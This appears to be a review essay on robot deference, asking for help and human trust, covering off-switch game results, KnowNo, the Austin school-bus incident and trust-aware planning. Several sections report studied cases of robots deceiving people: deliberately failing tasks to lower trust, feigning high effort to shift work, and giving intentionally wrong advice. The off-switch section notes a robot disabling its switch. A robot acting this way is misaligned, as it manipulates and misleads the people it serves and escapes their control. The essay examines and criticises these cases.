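With β at 5, this person makes the wrong choice 12 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake and 45 per cent of the time when only 1 is. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

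σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's choice to *U*) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for instance by lightning. The first term is what it gains because a person tends to press the switch when the action is bad. Without uncertainty, the first term is zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot artificially uncertain lowers the value it can deliver, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the person is the only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the off switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief and any pattern of human error,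 and showed that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. Neither work tried to measure these statistics for a real person.

### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows the latest order with one that estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far. The second robot then does whatever is best by that estimate.

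Suppose a person always wants the cup carried low, but says "high" by mistake one time in five. A robot that obeys every order is right 80 per cent of the time and never improves. To do better, it has to disobey some orders. If it follows the majority of the last three orders, it is right 90 per cent of the time, and if it uses the last five, it is right 94 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues proved that this holds in general when the robot's model is correct and each task is independent of the one before. The best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it follows every order only if the person never errs. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn from their orders. The proof assumes that preferences stay the same. Someone who has said "low" five times and now says "high" may have changed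 their mind, and the majority rule would ignore the new order.

The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the features could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. They also disobeyed more often than they should have, because orders that made sense to the person looked like errors to the robot.

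For example, suppose an arm can carry a cup fast and high, at medium speed and height, or slowly and low, and the robot scores each option by a weighted sum of speed and height. Whatever the weights, the middle option never scores higher than both extremes, so the robot has no reason to choose it. If a person wants the middle option, the robot will treat each order for it as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

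Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, and it still did better than blind obedience. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few. (Losey and colleagues' robots, which learned from pushes, had only two or three.)

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for a bad model. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a common method, will follow a single order if any set of preferences could explain it. The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders and count how many it would have followed if each had been the only one. If the share is well below 100 per cent, its model is probably missing something, and it should stay obedient. In the simulations, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well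 when they weren't.

This evidence all comes from proofs and from simulations with randomly generated preferences. Real preferences may be easier or harder to model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. That seems right for household robots, since a robot can't easily find out which features it lacks.

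### Corrections that state a fact

Some corrections are claims about the world, and the robot can check them. "The salt is in the other cabinet" is true or false whatever the speaker wants. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, built a decision rule for such claims. The robot can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker to clarify. If π is the probability that the claim is true, then

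expected loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of believing a false claim,

expected loss from rejecting = π × cost of dismissing a true one.

The robot goes to look if looking has a lower expected loss than accepting the claim, rejecting it or asking. In one example, a simulated person says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5 and accepting or rejecting would each have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot opens the cabinet, finds a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

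The robot doesn't always need to look. When it also used statistics on where objects usually are, it needed less checking and asking, and reached the wrong conclusion in only 4 of 340 new scenarios. The experiments used a text-only simulation, where opening a cabinet always reveals everything inside. A real camera might miss a saltshaker behind a plate, and the robot would then wrongly correct the person.

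This approach doesn't work for preferences. If someone says they want the cup lower, the robot can't check that by looking in a cabinet, and the person is usually the best available source.

### Approvals as questions

When a robot asks for approval, it chooses when and how to ask, then uses the person's answer to update its estimate. Suppose the kitchen arm estimates a 60 per cent chance that it has found the cup's handle, and the person judges such things correctly 95 per cent of the time. A "yes" raises the robot's estimate to 97 per cent, and a "no" lowers it to 7 per cent. If the person is right only 80 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises it to 86 per cent. The answer applies only to what the person saw, so if someone moves the cup after the "yes", the robot needs to ask again.

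The harder part is deciding when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. Their example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
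2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. The researchers collect a few hundred example scenarios and record the model's score for the correct option in each. If the target is 85 per cent and the correct option scored at least 0.2 in 85 per cent of the examples, the threshold is 0.2, with a small adjustment for the limited number of examples. When the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. When they score 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is, so the robot acts. In new scenarios of the same kind, the correct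 option will be among those that meet the threshold about 85 per cent of the time or more.

For tasks with several steps, the software uses the lowest score that a correct action received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. In a test of this method, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent. The comparison method added up the model's own scores until they passed a set total.

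| | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up scores | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the comparison method. It still asked at more than half of all steps, which many people would find tiring in their own kitchen. With a weaker language model, KnowNo met its target by asking more often.

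The guarantee depends on new scenarios resembling the examples, which the review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers less plausible when a robot takes many steps in a row. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot has identified the objects correctly, can carry out the chosen action, and gets a faithful answer from the person. If the person answers wrongly in 10 per cent of the cases where the robot asks, the success rate can fall below the target, and the method does not detect this.

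Later work has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer or better-timed questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that poorly calibrated scores leave too many options above the threshold, so the robot asks too often. It reports fewer requests for help when the scores are better calibrated. *INSIGHT* (2025) moves the decision to ask from the planner to the movement itself. It trains a network to use the uncertainty in a vision-language-action model's output over time to recognise when the model needs help, and found that conformal prediction alone was less suited to such continuous behaviour.

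### Putting a price on a question

KnowNo lets the designer choose a success rate, but the number of questions then follows from it. *PACT* (2026) scores the two together:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.60. One that is right 70 per cent of the time and asks at every tenth step scores higher, at 0.64, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. The formula has no term for how bad a mistake is, so this ranking may be reasonable for setting a table, but not for handing over medicine.

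Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include that term. Their robot has just failed at a task and must decide whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *d*, the expected costs are

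acting: 11 − 10*d*,

asking: 6 − 1.5*d*.

Acting and asking have the same expected penalty when *d* is about 0.59. If the robot is right 40 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for the question itself is 1 instead of 3, the robot should ask whenever *d* is below 0.82, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

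Pathak and Krishna tested how six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters decide whether to ask a question, using simulated failures and scripted answers. None of the models changed how often it asked based on the cost of a question. Three asked every time or nearly every time, whatever the cost. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so a rule such as "ask when you are less than 59 per cent sure" would not have worked. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. Larger models may do better, but they would need the same test.

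Force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a slip in 99 per cent of cases, while no method using camera images got above 55 per cent. A robot that has such data should check it before it interrupts anyone. One model's accuracy after asking the scripted person fell from 79 to 54 per cent when the person answered with phrases like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of the robot's own terms. The answers were still correct, but the model matched them to the wrong cause.

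### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless car acted on a wrong answer and passed a school bus that was loading students, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty car operated by Waymo, coming the other way, was the first to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

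The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who give driverless cars information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The car was right to stop without help and ask whether the signals were active, but the answer led it to drive on, which was more dangerous than waiting. The NTSB doesn't say how confident the car was or how its software weighed the answer, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose a car is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that remote staff answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 32 per cent. If waiting takes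 half a minute and driving on could kill a child, the car should stay where it is and ask for a second opinion.

The wording also made the answer easy to misjudge, because "no" means "don't" in most approvals, but here it removed the reason for stopping. A question such as "May I pass this bus?" would at least have made the effect of the answer clear to the agent.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

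In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office based its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, on their replies.

All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", and Zoox that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. The Austin case is evidence against relying on that safeguard, though it doesn't show that the safeguard never works, since a vehicle that correctly rejects bad advice produces no incident to investigate. But a car can reject an answer only if it has better information than the person answering, and it tends to ask for help when it doesn't.

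All seven companies also refused to say how often staff help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate the error rate *p* that the off-switch game depends on, so they can't tell whether one wrong answer about a school bus is one in a hundred or one in a million.

The companies differ in what remote staff may do. Tesla said that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo described its staff's input as suggestions, and the senator's office notes that nearly every company said its staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. Staff who give advice can misjudge the scene, and when staff drive remotely, their commands can also arrive too late. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres, can make remote driving dangerous.

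Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for remote staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The staff abroad make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local driving licence. Tesla gave no figures. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car set off, so distance and delay are unlikely to be the main explanation. The senator's office asks whether the agent held a US licence, but the answer isn't in the NTSB's preliminary report.

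The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published that report in March 2026. In a separate inquiry into Waymo's software, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining how Waymo cars behave around school buses in October 2025. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes.

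*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. Investigators have publicly tied only the 12 January incident to an answer from remote staff. The others may have had different causes, and the recall concerned a software fault.

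### Which inputs should bind

A stop should bind. In the off-switch game, a person who wrongly blocks a good action destroys its whole value of 10. In a kitchen, the person can usually press "continue" a few seconds later. If a mistaken stop costs 1 instead of 10, the expected value of deferring is

0.6 × (10 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10*p* = 6 − 4.6*p*,

and deferring beats acting until the person is wrong 87 per cent of the time. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action should accept stops from someone who errs in up to 9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent in the original game. A robot that obeys every stop will therefore lose little from most people's mistakes, and it is protected against its own misplaced confidence.

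Two objections remain to making a robot always obey its stop button. The first is that stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car halts on a railway crossing. The designer can define a safe stop in advance, such as clearing the crossing first, without letting the robot judge whether the person had a good reason. The second is that a toddler might press the button. It is better to decide beforehand who can reach it, because a robot that judges each press by how sensible the person seems may also misjudge an adult's press at the worst time.

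The same reasoning applies to "slower", "back off" and a refusal to approve a proposed grasp. Each makes the robot do less, and the person can usually reverse it easily.

When a robot has asked for approval to move, it should move only if the person approves and its own safety check also allows the movement, because a mistaken approval can injure someone before anyone can withdraw it. Suppose the person and the safety check each wrongly allow 5 per cent of dangerous movements. If their errors are independent, both will allow a dangerous movement 0.25 per cent of the time. Requiring both also means more needless waiting. If each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe movements, the robot will stand still in almost 10 per cent of the cases where it could have moved.

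Those figures assume that the person and the robot make errors independently. If the person sees only the robot's camera feed, both may miss the same child. If the robot asks because its own check is inconclusive, the person's answer is the only check left. In that case, the robot should treat the lack of a clear view as a reason to stay put, and ask a second person or wait for the scene to change. Similarly, the European Union's regulation allows a remote supervisor to stop or start autonomous mobile machinery or move it to a safe position, but requires the machine to carry out its safety functions itself even when the order comes from the supervisor.

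Steering commands are harder to classify, because a turn of the wheel can avoid a danger or create one. A car might limit the command of Trautman's driver, who looks up from a phone and jerks the wheel. But Trautman's operator in front of the lift knows that the crowd is about to clear, and a similar limit could keep the robot from acting on that knowledge. The robot should limit a command when a wrong movement could hurt someone, and tell the person that it has done so. If the command could only waste time or spill some water, the robot should follow it.

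Within those safety limits, the robot should follow the person's preferences by default. The person knows better than the robot how they like their tea carried, and the robot's model may leave out the feature they care about. If an order contradicts everything the person has asked for before, asking a short question is better than guessing whether the new order or the earlier ones were the mistake. The robot doesn't have to defer to the person in the same way on matters of fact. If the person says a cup is empty, for example, the robot can weigh it before turning it upside down.

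## How inputs and robot responses change trust

Whether a person lets a robot arm continue or presses the stop button depends partly on how much they trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the arm carry a cup. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do.

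People can trust automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. However, high trust is not necessarily poorly calibrated. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low.

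Trust can also be too general. A robot arm may handle plastic bottles well and wine glasses badly, so someone who trusts it equally with both will overtrust it with the glasses or undertrust it with the bottles.

### What an override reveals about trust

The person at the kitchen table stopped the arm ten centimetres early because the cup was close enough to take, not because they doubted the robot. People also override robots when their goal changes. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk and self-confidence as further reasons for taking over, and note that people sometimes do it just to learn how a system behaves.

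Suppose the arm delivers one drink each to 1,000 people. Of these, 100 distrust the arm, and 60 per cent of them stop it. Another 50 have changed their mind about the drink, and 80 per cent of them stop it. A further 100 like to take the cup early and always stop the arm to do so. The rest never stop it. The robot then receives 60 stops from distrust, 40 from a changed goal and 100 from a preference. If it treated every stop as distrust, it would be wrong 70 per cent of the time.

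A person's next action often indicates why they overrode the robot. Someone who has changed their goal steers towards the water, while someone who likes to take the cup early stops the arm at about the same place every time. Someone who doubts the robot may stop it only when the cup is full. The lack of an override is also ambiguous, since a busy person may leave a robot alone without trusting it.

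### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts. One count, *s*, grows with each success the person sees, and the other, *f*, grows with each failure. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

trust = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

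A success adds *w*ₛ to the first count and a failure adds *w*_f to the second. The starting counts represent the person's attitude before they have seen the robot work. Suppose they are (2, 2), and the robot then succeeds three times and fails once. If each event adds 1, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If a failure adds 3 instead, the counts become (5, 5) and trust ends at 0.5, where it started.

If the robot is in fact 90 per cent reliable, both people trust it too little, but for different reasons. The first has seen a small and unlucky sample. With a constant reliability *r*, trust eventually settles at

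*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f),

so the first person's trust approaches 0.90 and the second person's never gets past about 0.75.

| | Failure counts once | Failure counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 3 successes and 1 failure | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| After 90 successes and 10 failures | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| In the long run | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The robot would have to succeed 96 per cent of the time to earn a trust rating of 0.9 from the second person. Counting failures more heavily can still make sense when a failure means spilling hot tea on someone, but the rating then combines how often the robot fails with how much a failure matters, so a rating of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects three successes in four.

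Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The drones reported possible threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned typical values from 38 people and predicted the remaining person's ratings from their first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The second earlier model normally also uses people's interventions, but this comparison left them out.

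For most participants, failures changed trust more than successes did. The model did not fit everyone, because some people's trust kept rising and falling. Four people reported almost no trust throughout, however the drones performed, so a robot could have learned little about them by counting successes.

The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays the same. Suppose a person has seen 90 successes and 10 failures, and a faulty software update then cuts the robot's reliability to 50 per cent. After ten more tasks with five failures, trust in the model with equal weights is still 0.85. Long experience makes trust stable, but it also makes the person slow to notice that the robot has got worse.

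Guo and Yang update their estimate of trust after each completed task. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) uses the same kind of count but updates it at every step within a task, with a continuous score instead of "success" or "failure". For example, if a cup wobbles while the robot carries it, the estimate could fall before anything spills.

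Overrides complicate the count because the person doesn't see what the robot would have done. Suppose someone starts at (2, 2) and takes over whenever their trust is below 0.5. If the robot's first attempt succeeds, their trust rises to 0.6 and they keep watching. If it fails, their trust falls to 0.4, they do every later task themselves, and the count never changes again. With a robot that is 90 per cent reliable, one in ten such people would stop using it after the first attempt. Lee and See describe this loop in real systems, where people don't use a machine they distrust and so see little that could change their minds. They suggest it as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine becomes more reliable.

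### A robot that plans around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, include trust in the robot's planning model. Their trust POMDP represents the person's trust as a hidden state, as earlier systems represented the person's goal. The robot estimates trust from whether the person intervenes and predicts how each of its actions would change that trust. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward for the team, which can mean choosing an action because of its effect on trust.

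In one example, a robot clears three plastic water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, a person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, trust determines *b*, the probability of success that the person expects. The person then lets the robot continue with probability

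1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = *b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure).

Someone who expects the robot to succeed 90 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent chance of letting it take the glass, compared with 35 per cent for someone who expects it to succeed 70 per cent of the time. For a bottle, the chances are 71 and 67 per cent, so trust hardly matters. The robot therefore learns much more about trust from the glass. If it initially considers these two kinds of people equally likely, an intervention at the glass raises the probability that the person is the less trusting kind to 82 per cent, while an intervention at a bottle raises it only to 53 per cent.

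Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with larger drops when trust had been high. When people intervened, their trust stayed the same or dropped slightly. A model that included trust predicted interventions only a little better than one that gave each object a fixed expected success rate, and it had more parameters to fit, so the evidence that trust helps predict interventions is weak. The model also doesn't account for people who take the glass because they would rather carry it themselves. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), which builds a similar POMDP, gives low trust only as an example of why someone might take over.

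The researchers then compared a robot using the trust POMDP with one that ignored trust, testing 201 people online and 20 with a real robot arm. Each person worked with only one of the two robots, and both robots always succeeded. The robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which had the highest reward, while the robot using the trust POMDP started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

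| Interventions with the trust POMDP, compared with ignoring trust | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online (201 people) | 54% lower | 31% lower |
| Real arm (20 people) | 100% lower | 71% lower |

Teams scored significantly higher with the trust POMDP in both experiments, although average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The benefit came from people trusting the robot at the right moment. Since the robot never failed, every intervention was unnecessary, and people who let it carry the glass relied on it appropriately.

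### When more trust makes the result worse

Chen and colleagues also computed what the robot should do if it drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try then gives an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should take the glass. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

Under the best policy, the robot started with the fish can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person intervened, their trust was already low and the robot did not need to reduce it. If they let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points of reward. Leaving aside its other effects, this is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. With the original reward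 of 1 per bottle, the threshold would be 38 percentage points.

A robot that maximised trust rather than team reward started with the glass, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to take it. Its average reward over 10,000 simulated runs was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximised team reward. No real people took part, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details: a person who trusts a robot with a task it does badly will get worse results.

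### Estimating who will change their goal

The previous sections mostly assumed that the person's goal is the right one. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has identified a better goal. For example, a person steers towards the left of two bottles, but that bottle is too heavy for the arm. The robot uses the joystick input only as information, and its own actions move the arm. A robot designed only to maximise task performance would therefore always go to the right-hand bottle and ignore the person.

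Nikolaidis and colleagues give each person an adaptability *a*, the probability that they switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot move toward it. The robot estimates *a* and the person's goal together. Suppose it starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate of *a* is 0.5. It moves right, and the person keeps steering left. The probability of that is 1 − *a*, so the average falls to 0.25, and to 0.17 after a second refusal.

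The robot also receives a penalty for moving towards a different goal from the person's. In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points, the other was worth 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32. Three such steps subtracted 0.96 and four subtracted 1.28, so the robot could keep moving towards the better bottle for about three steps before the penalties outweighed its one-point advantage. The robot leads an adaptable person to the better bottle but gives in to a stubborn one.

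Fifty-one people each tried one of three robots. Each person chose which of two bottles to pick up, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. One robot always went to the better bottle, one always helped with the person's choice, and the third used the adaptive method. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went to the better bottle at least once in three attempts, and 9 did so on the last attempt. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always helped with their choice changed their goal.

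People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that ignored them, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that always followed people, but with groups of 16 and 17, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison with the robot that ignored people is also flawed. The researchers told only the other two groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow them, so some of the distrust in the unwarned group may have come from surprise.

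The experiment measured how willing people were to follow the robot, but it cannot show whether they followed for good reasons. The bottles were placed symmetrically on the table, and one was better only because the researchers had assigned it more points. A robot that was wrong about which bottle was better would have estimated the same adaptability and led the same people to the worse one.

### Is this manipulation?

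A robot that plans around a person's trust or adaptability chooses its actions partly to influence what the person believes or wants. The objection is that this bypasses the person's judgement. The clearest case is a robot that deliberately drops a bottle, because this gives the person false evidence about what the robot can do.

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how a robot can take advantage of a person's trust without anyone programming it to. A person and a robot are setting a table over two rounds. Both want more plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot can bring up to two plates at a time. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot brings two in each round and the person brings none. If the person has to infer the effort from the robot's actions and trusts that they aren't misleading,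 the robot brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two.

| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person takes its actions at face value | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2. A more suspicious person fares better in some cases. If they have good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot and realise that it may be trying to influence them, the robot's best option is to bring all four plates.

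The robot in this example has its own reason to save effort, while the table-clearing robot shares a reward with the person. But sharing a reward isn't enough to prevent the problem. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. They share the goal of finishing quickly and without injury. If the robot assumes that a distrustful person does the opposite of what it recommends, it deliberately gives that person the wrong advice. When trust is near the middle, it even gives bad advice to lower trust further, because a predictably contrary person is as useful to it as a predictably obedient one. If it assumes instead that a distrustful person ignores it and decides alone, it advises honestly.

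Guo and colleagues corrected most of this by adding a bonus for recommendations that turn out to be right, with a larger bonus early in the mission. When people really did the opposite of what the robot advised, the bonus lowered the mission score from −768 to −833, given an accurate robot and low initial trust. Final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. When the robot wrongly expected this behavior from people who were just ignoring its advice, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763. Few people are likely to do the exact opposite of what a robot advises, so the honest policy is probably better even on performance alone.

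Defenders of trust-aware robots can also reply that influence is unavoidable. A robot that starts with the wine glass also affects trust, even if it doesn't plan to. This is a good reply for the order of the objects, because each success is real evidence, though incomplete, since a robot that carries bottles well may still drop glasses. The reply doesn't cover deliberate failures. Chen and colleagues note that their arm had no way to speak. A robot that can speak could instead say that it usually drops glasses, which would lower trust in its handling of glasses, where trust should be low, without lowering trust in its other tasks.

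The main defence of mutual adaptation is that the robot gives way to a person who insists. This protects stubborn people better than accommodating ones, who may give in without agreeing. Some influence may be welcome. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot could hold back to keep a person from relying on it too much. The person could agree to that beforehand. A reasonable test is whether the method would still work if the robot explained what it was doing. A robot could pass this test by saying "The left bottle is too heavy for me", but not by pretending to be unable to carry a second plate.

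### Showing the robot's belief through its motion

Two studies from 2026 take a more open approach and let the person see what the robot has inferred. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot does this through the direction in which it moves. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, the shortest path to the tissue looks like the shortest path to the cup, and the person can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick. Their robot bends its path away from the cup, so that only the tissue explains it. At each step it picks the movement with the highest value of

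λ × (log *p*(movement | inferred goal) − log *p*(movement | likeliest other goal)) − distance left to the inferred goal.

Here *p* is the probability that a person heading for that goal would make the movement. If a straight movement has a probability of 0.4 for both objects, the term in brackets is zero. If a curved movement has a probability of 0.5 for the tissue and 0.1 for the cup, the term is about 1.6. The weight λ sets how much extra distance the robot accepts to make its movement clear.

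Twenty people used the method in a two-dimensional simulation with two objects close together. The researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked whether the robot had understood the person's intention and which object it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 (shortest path) | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot understood me" | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred object correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
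| How intuitive (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How good the collaboration was (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

When the robot took the shortest path, people's guesses about its belief were close to chance accuracy. Some participants found the clearest motion too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Clear motion reduced their joystick input by 27 per cent and raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25, but it lengthened attempts from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

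The second system, by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, uses how readily the arm yields. When the robot is unsure of the goal, it adds resistance that depends on the angle between the person's input and the direction it favours:

resistance = *K* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos(angle)).

In the study, *K* was 10 and *d*₁ was 2, and *d*₂ grew with the robot's confidence. When *d*₂ is 1, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second meets 1 newton of resistance if it moves in the favoured direction, 2 newtons if it moves sideways and 3 if it moves in the opposite direction. Above a confidence threshold, the minus sign changes to a plus and the resistance becomes a spring-like pull towards the target of the blended command. This pull is strongest when the person's input agrees with the robot's direction. A similar field steers the person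 away from arm positions in which the robot would become hard to control.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, grasped objects on a desk using a game controller and a haptic device. With the game controller, they could see how quickly the arm responded but felt no force from the stick. In some tasks, a sound signaled them to switch objects once or twice mid-reach. They were faster with the guidance field than with teleoperation or ordinary blending, and their commands agreed more with the robot's. Ordinary blending did not improve agreement over teleoperation, and it did worse when people switched back and forth. Ten of the twelve preferred the guidance field.

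### Did the studies measure calibration?

Neither study measured whether people trusted the robot more when it was right than when it was wrong. The guidance-field study measured trust with a single item, "I trusted the system to provide appropriate assistance", and the scores rose. The robot's estimate must have been out of date at times during the switching tasks, but the study reports no separate measure of how people responded then. Greater agreement is good only if the robot has the right goal, because agreement on the wrong goal means the robot has led the person astray.

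*Legible Shared Autonomy* comes closer, because its question about the inferred object has a correct answer. People who can identify the robot's belief have the information they need to calibrate their reliance. Liu and colleagues did not test what people do when the robot is confident and wrong, and they acknowledge that clear, forceful help could then be harder to resist. In their system, the person's share of the motion falls from 60 to 20 per cent as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. If the robot is certain of the wrong object and right next to it, a person pushing directly away at full speed only slows its approach to 60 per cent of full speed, until their input changes the robot's belief.

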